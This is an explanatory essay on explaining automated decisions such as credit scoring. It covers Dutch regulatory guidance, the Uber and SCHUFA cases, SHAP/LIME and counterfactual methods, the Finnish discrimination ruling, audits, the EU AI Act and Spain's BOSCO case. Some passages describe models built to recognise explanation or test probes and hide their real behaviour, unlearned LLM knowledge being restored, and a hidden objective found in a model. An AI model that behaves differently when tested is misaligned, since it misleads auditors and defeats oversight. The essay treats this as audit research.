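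This leaves the boundary between opaque models and those that companies can partly explain rather uncertain. If no technique can completely explain even the latter, someone has to judge how much explanation is enough, and the answer may depend on the decision at stake. But the authority's position on opaque models is fairly clear. A company must work out before using one whether it can meet its duty to explain. Since the authority believes that no sufficient technique exists yet, the natural conclusion is that companies shouldn't let opaque models make significant decisions alone.

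The authority rejects the idea that a company could avoid the problem by having a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, make the decision and write the reasons. In its example, a model answers "3" when someone asks for the square root of 9, and then explains that 3 times 3 is 9. The explanation is correct, but it doesn't describe how the model produced its answer, and the authority argues that a language model can't assess its own parameters or training. A loan applicant would be in a worse position than someone checking this arithmetic, because she has no way to find out whether the high debts mentioned in the letter influenced the decision.

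The draft also cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. It recommends a short first layer that gives the decision, the most relevant data and the person's rights, with more detail a click away. Its example of a bad explanation is a letter that says a loan applicant scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The better version says that the amount he asked to borrow had the most significant impact.

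That is a clear improvement, but it may not be enough. The applicant now knows what mattered most and can probably guess that he asked for too much, but he doesn't know whether the company would have lent him half the amount or nothing at all. The authority's own list of what a specific explanation should contain seems to require more than its model sentence provides.

Companies also worry that people will use explanations to cheat. The authority accepts that a company may shorten an explanation to protect a genuine trade secret or to avoid a concrete, demonstrable risk of manipulation, but the company must still give one. A company that withholds information must say so, give the reason, and tell the person that she can complain to the authority or go to court.

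### SCHUFA's new score and Uber's drivers

Replacing a complicated score with a simpler one may be easier than explaining it. PPC Land (2026) reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it had calculated individual scores. In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score based on 12 criteria instead of the roughly 250 attributes it had used before. Each criterion gives a certain number of points, and people can look up their points and add them up.

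Someone who disagrees with the total can now find the criterion on which she lost points and check the entry behind it. She can repeat the calculation, so she doesn't have to trust a separate explanation. In the Dutch draft's terms, SCHUFA has moved its score towards the insightful end of the spectrum.

She still can't learn from the points why a criterion deserves its weight, what score a particular lender requires, or what else the lender considers. So she could understand her score completely and not know why a bank turned her down. And some facts in a credit file, such as the age of an account, improve only with time.

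Uber drivers faced a more basic problem, because they had not been properly told that a computer was making decisions about them. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against the company for events between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that this broke Article 22's ban on fully automated decisions, and that Uber had told drivers too little about the practice, contrary to Article 13.

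Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters) quotes a spokesperson who said Uber's policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. The company maintains that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which also cut off drivers' income from the platform, although Uber says they were usually brief.

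The authority's main objection was that no human had assessed the cases, and PPC Land notes that the published summary doesn't divide the fine between that finding and the lack of information. An earlier fine from the same set of complaints is a better guide to the penalty for a bad explanation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, records that the Dutch authority fined Uber 10 million euros in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers. Uber is contesting that fine too.

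The legal basis of the new fine may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could leave a decision entirely to a computer even if a human could have made it. Britain has already loosened its version of the rule. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mills & Reeve, explains that companies there can now rely on their own legitimate interests to automate some decisions, provided they inform people and offer a human review. If more countries allow computers to decide alone, people will depend more on the explanation to know when to ask for a human review.

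In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five didn't know they had a right to human intervention. Some companies may also be unaware of their duties. After examining a sample of Dutch debt collection agencies, the authority thought there was a real chance that some were making fully automated decisions without realising it, according to the Dutch news agency ANP's report *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026). Such agencies are unlikely to give debtors a good explanation.

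### What makes an explanation usable

An affected person can use an explanation only if it is true of her case, she can understand it, and it gives her enough information to contest the decision or change the outcome.

An explanation is true of the woman's case only if the factors it cites affected her result. Suppose the bank tells her that it refused her because she had been in her job for only 8 months. If the network would also have refused her after 8 years, then on Vaassen's account of causes the bank has given her the wrong reason, even if short employment lowers most people's scores. This is the hardest condition for her to check, because she can't run the model.

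The bank can more easily test whether she can understand the explanation, by showing its letter to a few customers and asking them what they would do next. Customers may misunderstand the letter even when everything in it is correct.

A true and clear explanation can still lack the detail a person needs to challenge a decision. An Uber driver would understand "We suspended your account because we suspected fraud." But if the system had flagged him for taking an unnecessary detour, he would need to know which trip it was before he could show that the road had been closed. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens raises a similar objection to online tests that give employers more detailed results than job applicants. It believes applicants will find it difficult, if not impossible, to defend themselves against an assessment when they can't see the results.

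The information a person needs to contest a decision can differ from what they need to change the outcome. The Dutch authority describes a man in Finland who asked why a lender had automatically rejected him. He found out he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. This didn't help him get a loan, but it gave him nearly ideal grounds for a discrimination complaint. If the lender had told him only that it would have approved a smaller loan, supposing that was also true, he might have accepted the smaller loan and never learned that his sex and language had counted against him.

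## Are explanations of opaque models true, and do they help people?

A neural network that rejects a loan application produces a score but no reasons. If the bank owes the applicant reasons, it usually has to get them from a second program, which feeds the network altered versions of her application and identifies which changes affect the score. This post-hoc explanation can be wrong even if the network works as intended and nobody at the bank wants to deceive her, and even a correct explanation may be no use to her.

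### How SHAP and LIME weigh the factors

SHAP and LIME give each factor in a decision a weight, such as −30 for debts. SHAP adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It treats the factors as the team and the score as the team's winnings or losses. SHAP adds the factors one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages the changes over every possible order.

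Suppose a network uses only income and debts to score an applicant. It gives her 50 points with neither figure, 60 with only her income, 30 with only her debts, and 20 with both.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debts | 50 to 60: +10 | 60 to 20: −40 |
| Debts, then income | 30 to 20: −10 | 50 to 30: −20 |
| Average | 0 | −30 |

The weights add up to −30, the change from the starting score of 50 to her final score of 20, as SHAP guarantees. But income gets a weight of 0 even though it changed the score in both orders. It added 10 points when the network had no other information, and subtracted 10 once her debts were included, perhaps because past borrowers who earned well but still owed a lot often failed to repay.

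A letter based on these weights would tell her that only her debts mattered. If the bank approves anyone with at least 25 points, the letter would be badly misleading. Her debts alone gave her 30 points, so she would have got the loan if the bank had ignored her income.

Most networks need a number for every input, so a factor can't simply be left out. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) explains that SHAP fills the gap with values from a background set of data. The 50 points in the example would then be the average score of the people in that set. The applicant's debts may look high compared with those of everyone who applied, but ordinary compared with those of other people the bank refused, in which case they get less weight. The number of combinations doubles with every extra factor. With 20 factors there are more than a million, so the software tries a sample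 and estimates the weights from that.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) looks for a simple formula that imitates the network for applicants similar to her. It makes many copies of her application, changes the figures in each by random amounts, and runs them all through the network. It then chooses the formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

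Here x′ is one of the altered applications, f(x′) is the network's score for it and g(x′) is the formula's score. The squared difference between the scores measures how poorly the formula matches the network. The term π(x′) makes errors count for more when the altered application is close to hers, and Ω(g) penalises formulas that use many factors, which keeps the explanation short. The weights in the chosen formula are the explanation. According to Slack and colleagues, a common version of SHAP solves the same problem with different choices of π and Ω.

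LIME's explanation depends on which altered applications count as close to the original. The woman in the loan example exceeds the bank's 35% limit by 60 euros a month. If LIME changes each figure by no more than 20 euros, the bank refuses every altered application, and the formula that best imitates those decisions gives every figure zero weight. The effect of her debts shows up only with larger changes. Anyone who knows the bank's rule can see that the zero-weight formula is wrong, but with a neural network there may be nothing to check the explanation against.

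### Counterfactuals and the Finnish loan case

To find a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for altered versions of the application that the bank would approve and reports the one closest to the original. It needs a measure of distance, and often a list of facts that it may not change. Under the 35% rule, the woman would get the loan if she paid 60 euros a month less on her debts or earned about 172 euros a month more. Both explanations are true, and the program's choice between them depends on how the programmer compares a euro of debt with a euro of income. The program has no information about which change she could manage.

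The bank can check a counterfactual more easily than a SHAP weight, by running the altered application through the model. But the search returns only one of many true statements, and the ones it leaves out may matter more.

AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man who was buying building materials online in July 2015. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. He was in his thirties, lived in a sparsely populated area and had no record of missed payments. Svea Ekonomi didn't look into his income. It relied on another firm's score, which awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the same sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.

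A program allowed to change any of these facts could have found both counterfactuals at once. But a programmer who wanted to give applicants practical advice would probably have told it not to change sex or mother tongue, because an applicant can't make Swedish their mother tongue. That restriction makes counterfactuals useful for getting a loan, but here it would have hidden the evidence of discrimination.

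According to PPC Land's summary of the Dutch draft, he learned this by asking. But AlgorithmWatch reports that the company first told him it didn't have to justify its decision, and then that it had used a statistical credit rating. He complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year. The obstacle was secrecy, since the score was a fairly simple points system that nobody needed SHAP to understand.

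The ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which banned the practice in March 2018 and backed the ban with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. A European Data Protection Board notice, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, gives the date and describes a separate order to tell a complainant how the company's automated decisions worked. In a statement published by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman called the ruling the first on discrimination in automated lending, but said other lenders used similar scores.

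Finland's Financial Supervisory Authority, FIN-FSA, later reminded banks that the tribunal had ruled out any use of gender in credit decisions and had found the use of native language "particularly reprehensible". FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) found that some lenders still hadn't checked whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with discrimination law. From November 2026, lenders in Finland must generally give the grounds for a refusal in writing if the customer asks.

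### When methods give different reasons

Most companies could run several explanation methods on the same decision, and the methods often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy contribute to a loan refusal in one explanation and count against the refusal in another.

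Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods that use a model's internal calculations to work out how sensitive its output is to a small change in each input. One measure is the share of top factors that two methods have in common. If LIME lists debts, employment and age, and SHAP lists debts, income and employment, they share two of three. A stricter measure counts only factors in the same position on both lists. Here only debts qualifies, so the score is one of three.

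The researchers tried the methods on models trained with several kinds of data, including records of defendants scored by COMPAS, an American program that estimates the risk of reoffending. For a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on German loan applications with 20 facts about each person. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. LIME and SHAP largely agreed about photographs, where both worked with patches of the image, so the amount of disagreement varies with the data.

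These results don't prove that the methods are wrong. In the two-factor example, income adds 10 points if it is added first and subtracts 10 if it is added last, while SHAP reports the average, 0. It could be correct to say that the applicant's income helped her, hurt her or made no difference, because each claim answers a slightly different question. But she isn't told which question her explanation answers. A bank that can choose the method also has some freedom to choose the reason it gives, which is hard to reconcile with laws that require the real one.

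In one study, experts had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations of the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. They often favoured SHAP. The study was small, and the researchers chose the pairs to show various levels of agreement, so we can't use it to estimate how often explanations conflict in practice. But if specialists choose arbitrarily, a loan officer is unlikely to choose better.

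Krishna and colleagues point out that testing which explanation is correct requires knowing how much each factor matters to the model, which nobody knows in most real applications. Another test is to remove the supposedly important factors, retrain the model and see how much worse it gets, but an outsider who can only send applications to a bank's model can't do this. Researchers can get around the problem by building a model in which they already know how much each factor matters.

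### Explanations that hide the real reason

Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated as blatantly as possible. One used only race to decide whether a COMPAS defendant was high-risk, and another used only gender to judge German loan applicants. LIME and SHAP easily identified these factors in the original models. The researchers then modified the models so that they still discriminated against real people but treated differently the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create.

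This works because changing facts at random produces profiles unlike any in the data, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A carmaker can cheat on an emissions test in much the same way, using software that detects the test and lowers the engine's emissions until it ends.

LIME's explanations of the modified COMPAS model ranked an irrelevant factor first for every defendant in the test, although race still decided every case. For the German loans, another factor replaced gender in 91% of cases. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool, and the attempts worked in 84% and 85% of cases. The models built to fool SHAP also discriminated less than the originals, making the same decision for 91% of the defendants and 80% of the loan applicants, while the models built to fool LIME matched the originals every time.

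Doing this takes deliberate fraud, and a supervisor who compared outcomes for real people of different races would notice a model this crude, though an applicant who had only her own letter would not. The experiment also points to a problem for honest companies. Their explanations depend partly on how the network scores improbable people, and because there were few such people in its training data, those scores may be close to meaningless.

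There isn't much evidence that these methods have become reliable since. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That might make the models easier to explain, but two methods could also end up agreeing on the wrong reason. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the kind of attack that Slack and colleagues devised, so researchers were still working on the problem six years later. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority still considered none of the available techniques sufficient on its own.

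Even if the methods worked perfectly, they would have a more basic limit. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, reports that three researchers in Germany have shown that the most popular explanation methods can't, by their mathematical nature, reveal whether a decision was wrong. That account is second-hand, but an example illustrates the general point. SHAP and LIME describe how a network treated an application. Suppose the network gives too much weight to short employment, and the woman would have repaid her loan. A faithful explanation would report the weight given to her 8 months in the job, but it wouldn't show that this weight was too large. She would have to find the mistake herself, so the value of the explanation depends on what people do with it.

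### Does it help to see how a model works?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see its workings. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online in the United States estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its size and its distance from the subway. Some had a price model that used all eight, and others had one that used only the size and the number of bathrooms. Half of each group saw the model's formula, and the other half saw only the result. The two-fact formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The researchers chose flats for which both models nearly always gave the same rounded price, so differences in people's answers could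 only come from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then judged twelve more. A fifth of them had no model, for comparison. For each new flat, the rest guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-factor formula guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw the eight-factor formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. A complete description of a model can evidently leave lay people less able to predict what it will do than no description.

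Even the people who understood the short formula didn't use the model better. On ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-factor model without its formula. This was a mistake, because the model's predictions were on average better than their own. They rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this difference didn't reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment.

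The last flat in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 700,000 dollars for the two extra bathrooms, an absurd amount for a home that size. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed the price of a bathroom.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Did seeing the formula make the large error harder to correct? |
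|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they saw a model | No |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing at the model's prediction, and a warning for half the participants | Yes without the warning, no with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that people who understood the formula had just correctly guessed its inflated price, and that this number influenced their own estimate. The effect remained when the fourth experiment removed the guess, so the guess can't fully explain the effect. The second was that people busy with a formula didn't notice that the flat was unusual. In the same experiment, half the participants saw a message saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With this message, people who saw the formula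 did about as well as those who didn't.

The third experiment fits this explanation too. People had already thought about each flat themselves, and may have noticed the bathrooms before the formula could distract them. A bank could copy this by having its loan officers form a view of each application before they see the score, and by flagging applicants who differ greatly from the people in the training data.

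The study is weak evidence that explanations are harmful in general. The participants saw the true workings of a simple model, not a SHAP or LIME explanation of a complicated one. They were also in the position of a loan officer, who judges a stranger's case with a model's help. An applicant knows her own case and would probably notice a wrong figure about herself without a warning. How much people benefit from transparency probably depends on such details. *Transparency you can trust* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on how people interact with computers and robots, and found no clear answer on whether transparency helps users, because so much depended on the context.

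### Understanding or giving up

A study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin put participants closer to the position of an affected person. It asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI, according to UCD Smurfit School's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Some learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and the rest got no explanation.

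Explanations made people more confident that the process was reliable, with an average of 4.22 on a seven-point scale against 2.82 for those who got none. Their emotional trust was also higher, at 3.60 against 2.72. The average intention to appeal was lower, at 4.46 with a general account of the AI and 4.33 with an account of how it had reached its recommendation, against 5.26 without an explanation.

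Courts might welcome these results, which the press release presents as a way to strengthen trust. People could be less inclined to appeal because they have understood that the ruling is sound, or because a courteous explanation has persuaded them to give up. Either saves everyone time when the ruling is correct, but someone who gives up when it is wrong loses a case they should have won.

Some of the figures suggest that understanding was not the main reason explanations lowered people's intention to appeal. The general account of how the AI system works lowered it by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for the account of the recommendation. Yet a general account can't tell a person whether the system made a mistake in her case. Feeling respected was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship. People can feel respected by an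 explanation without learning anything they could use in an appeal.

Feeling respected has some value of its own. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, a study of how people could challenge courts that use AI, argues that a chance to contest a decision matters because it both corrects errors and respects people's dignity. But if a court makes people feel respected and this discourages them from making good appeals, it has served their dignity at the expense of correcting errors.

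The study's averages can't settle the question because they don't compare correct decisions with wrong ones. A better experiment would give people a case file with all the relevant facts and randomly vary whether the decision was right. In the invented figures below, half of 200 people have received a wrong decision.

| | Appeals against 100 wrong decisions | Appeals against 100 correct decisions | All appeals |
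|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| An explanation that only reassures people | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| An explanation that people understand and use | 65 | 15 | 80 |

One explanation leads 20 people to accept wrong decisions they would otherwise have challenged, while the other helps people work out whether they have a case. Both reduce appeals by a third, so a researcher who counted only total appeals would consider them equally good.

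The experiment should also include an explanation as long and polite as the real one but with nothing about the person's case. If it reduces appeals by the same amount, the information in the real explanation isn't what persuades people. Participants should say what they think went wrong, because someone can appeal against a wrong decision for a bad reason and lose. Some explanations should be false in the way that SHAP and LIME explanations can be, to test whether people notice. A letter that wrongly blames the woman's debts might lead her to spend a year paying them off.

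Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could detect the harm in their experiment only because they had included flats the model mispriced. Few experiments seem to apply the same idea to people contesting decisions about themselves. Surveys of trust and satisfaction are easier to run, and companies may prefer the results.

A bank or court that changes the letters explaining its decisions could learn a good deal about their effect from its own records. If the new letters help people judge their cases, fewer appeals should fail, while the number that succeed should stay the same or rise. If successful appeals also fall, people may be giving up on good cases, or the bank or court may be making fewer mistakes. To find out which, it would have to review a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

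## What must a regulator or court be able to inspect?

A bank that reviews a sample of its own refusals may conclude that nearly all of them were correct. Its supervisor can't simply accept that, and must also determine whether the bank's model treats thousands of applicants lawfully. Even a perfect explanation of one refusal is weak evidence of that. If the bank secretly applied a stricter debt limit to women than to men, every refusal letter could truthfully give high debts as the reason, and only someone who compared many decisions would notice.

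Courts often need the same kind of evidence, although they decide one dispute at a time. The Finnish tribunal that ruled against Svea Ekonomi had to know how the scoring system treated women and Swedish speakers before it could find that refusing one man credit was discriminatory.

### What an inspector can examine

| What the inspector gets | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
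| Source code | Which explicit rules the program applies, or how the company trained its model | What a trained network does with an application, because that depends on the weights |
| Weights | How the model responds to any input the inspector tries | Why it responds that way, or what happened in past cases |
| Training data | Whose records the model learned from, and whether those records were biased | Which of the patterns in the data the model picked up |
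| Documentation | What the company intended, tested and knew | Whether the account is true and up to date |
| Logs | What the system did in real cases, and which version did it | How it would have treated people who never applied |
| The company's test results | How often the system was wrong on the chosen tests, and for whom | How it does on cases the company left out |
| Query access | How the system responds to the inspector's own test cases | Rare behaviour that no test case happened to trigger |

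Source code is most useful when it contains the decision rule, as in the bank's one-rule program. The code that runs a neural network mostly describes how to load the weights and do the arithmetic, and a hospital could use almost the same code to read X-rays.

Documentation is easier to read, but its accuracy depends on the company's honesty and diligence. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information patchy and often missing. They also point out that a document describes a system at one moment, so it may be wrong once the bank retrains its model. An inspector can catch this by comparing the version numbers in the logs and the documents.

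Logs are especially valuable when people act on a system's output. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes a program at Portugal's national employment agency that rates unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. Job counsellors then choose what help to offer, such as retraining or advice on a CV. Even unlimited tests of the program wouldn't show whether counsellors follow its ratings, or whether they overrule them more often for some people than for others.

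With query access, the supervisor could submit each loan application twice, changing only the applicant's sex. If the answers are always the same, the model doesn't use sex directly. It may still use something that differs between men and women, such as part-time work, and the supervisor would need data on real applicants to find out how much that matters.

### Comparing refusal rates

A supervisor can find evidence of unequal treatment without knowing how a model works internally. In a hypothetical example, North Bank and South Bank each receive applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and both refuse 20% of the men and 40% of the women. The supervisor then separates the applicants with low debts from those with high debts.

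| | Men refused | Women refused |
|---|---|---|
| North Bank, low debts | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| North Bank, high debts | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
| North Bank, everyone | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| South Bank, low debts | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| South Bank, high debts | 120 of 200 (60%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| South Bank, everyone | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

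North Bank treats men and women with similar debts alike. It refuses more women because more of its female applicants have high debts. South Bank's male and female applicants have the same mix of debts, yet it refuses women with low debts three times as often as men with low debts. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference with 800 people in each group, but it could easily explain it if the bank had refused one of ten men and three of ten women.

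These figures don't prove that South Bank broke the law. The women may have had lower incomes or shorter credit histories, so the supervisor should ask the bank for an explanation and repeat the comparison with those facts included. North Bank may also have broken the law. If high debts don't reliably predict who repays, the bank may have no good justification for a rule that rejects twice as many women as men.

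The comparison also requires data that the supervisor may not have. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask about an applicant's race except on mortgage applications, so investigators of other loans have had to estimate it from surnames and addresses. Nobody can observe whether the people the bank refused would have repaid, so it is hard to work out how many refusals were mistakes.

### What black-box tests miss

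Comparing outcomes and submitting test cases are both black-box methods, because the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need white-box access, which means being able to examine and modify the model's internals. It argues that they need access to the model's training data, its documentation and the developer's own test results as well.

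Part of their argument is that access to the weights makes rare failures easier to find. A black-box tester has to guess which inputs might cause trouble. A tester with the weights can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use this to work towards a failure step by step. The tester can also retrain the model slightly to check for a dangerous ability it doesn't normally display.

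Later experiments support them on this point. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested language models whose developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge. They could undo the best removal methods with as few as 16 steps of further training. Black-box tests can show that a model has an ability, but if they don't find one, the tester may not have asked in the right way. In another 2025 experiment, run by the AI company Anthropic, teams with a model's weights and training data found an objective its makers had hidden in it, while a team with only query access did not.

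How much a regulator needs white-box access depends on the standard it enforces. South Bank's supervisor is looking for a pattern in ordinary decisions and has thousands of them to study, so white-box access might add little to the evidence of unequal refusal rates. An authority that wants to know whether a chatbot would ever help someone make a weapon is looking for behaviour that may occur once in a million conversations, so it has a much stronger case for demanding the weights.

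Black-box testing is also vulnerable to fraud. Slack and colleagues built models that treated artificial test cases differently from real people. A dishonest bank could use such a model to deceive its supervisor, or show the supervisor a different model from the one it uses on customers. Records of real decisions are a good check on both kinds of fraud, provided the bank can't edit them.

### The EU AI Act

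The EU's AI Act gives authorities nearly all of these kinds of access, but in stages. The company that supplies a high-risk system, such as software for assessing creditworthiness, must write technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into use, and must keep it for ten years. The documentation has to cover the system's design, the origin of its training data and its test results, including any potentially discriminatory effects. The system must record events automatically, and both the supplier and the organisation that uses it generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.

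The supplier must also give the organisation instructions that explain how accurate the system is, how to interpret its output and when it may fail. These could be important to a bank that bought its software from another firm and couldn't otherwise explain it.

Under Article 74, the authority that enforces these rules can see the documentation and the data used to train and test the system. For banks, that authority will usually be the financial supervisor. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and only after other tests and checks have proved insufficient. Leaving the code until last makes sense for a neural network, whose code reveals little, but less so for a program of explicit rules, where reading the code could well be the quickest check. The article doesn't mention weights, so a supervisor that wanted them might have to argue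 that they count as part of the code.

These requirements do not apply to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of 2026 amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, took effect earlier, in August 2025. Companies that release a new model must keep documentation for the European Commission and national authorities on how they trained and tested it, give information to firms that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Makers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

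The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information that month. If the documents aren't enough to judge whether a company complies, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets it demand access through the company's interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording could permit white-box tests. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

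These documents mostly go to authorities in confidence, separately from what companies tell the public. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the developers of such models on 100 indicators of openness. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after release.

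The fall is partly due to the researchers introducing new indicators and scoring some companies for the first time. The index also rewards disclosure without measuring whether a regulator could use the information. But the low scores for training data suggest that an authority will usually have to use its legal powers to find out what went into a model.

### Independent audits

For most high-risk systems, including credit scoring, the AI Act lets the supplier check its own compliance. An authority may examine the system later, but no outsider has to examine it before it is used. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires independent audits. Such audits could help where an authority has the legal right to examine a model but no staff who know how.

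New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated tools to screen candidates to have the tools audited for bias every year. According to Bell and colleagues, employers must also tell candidates about the tool and the qualifications or characteristics it considers. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The auditor has to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divide each rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If North Bank and South Bank were employers, each company's tool would select 80% of men and 60% of women, so both would report a ratio of 0.75 for women. The public could see from this ratio that the tools select men and women at different rates, but not which company treats similar people differently. An auditor would need access to individual records to find that out.

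Many employers may not have published even this much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers in New York, and they found only 18 audit reports. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. Outsiders need a way to find out which employers an audit requirement covers.

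### The BOSCO case

BOSCO, the program whose code Spain's government withheld, determines who gets the *bono social*, an electricity discount for vulnerable customers. Electricity companies use it to check data about each applicant, such as income, family circumstances and disability, against the legal criteria. A royal decree and a ministerial order set out those criteria, so BOSCO is a rule-based system that a competent programmer could presumably read.

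On 17 September 2018 Civio, a Spanish journalism and transparency foundation, asked the government for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other document that explained how it worked. According to the Supreme Court's judgment in the case, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), the ministry didn't reply, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council. The ministry then argued that disclosure would endanger national security and personal data, that someone could use the code to copy the program, and that source code wasn't public information because it was neither "content" nor a "document".

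In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property law. It dismissed the security argument because the ministry had barely explained it. The ministry handed over one document describing what the program does and how, and another listing the situations an applicant might be in and how the program would respond to each.

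Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says that in 2019 Civio revealed errors in BOSCO that had kept eligible people from getting the discount. In court, Civio said, for example, that BOSCO refused widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the law didn't require. Civio wanted the code so that it could look for other errors.

A Madrid court rejected the claim in December 2021. It held that an official body made the decision and merely used BOSCO as a tool, so anyone who disagreed could appeal in the usual way. It also thought the two documents were enough to show how the program worked and whether it worked correctly.

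That second argument is weak because a specification describes what the programmers meant to build, which may differ from what they built. If they misread the law, the error may appear in the specification as well as the code, and someone who knows the law can find it there. But a coding mistake won't appear in the specification, and the test cases can reveal it only if one of them happens to trigger it.

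The court also accepted the government's evidence on security. An official who oversaw the ministry's computer systems had testified that attackers could search the code for undiscovered weaknesses and use them to reach connected databases, including those of the tax agency and social security. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre said publishing source code makes any application's weaknesses more serious. The National Court upheld the decision in April 2024 and repeated the official's warning that intruders might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

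At a Supreme Court hearing on 8 July 2025, Civio said that if it couldn't have the whole program, it would accept the part that makes the decision, so that it could check the code against the law. The court ruled in Civio's favour on 11 September and ordered the government to provide the source code.

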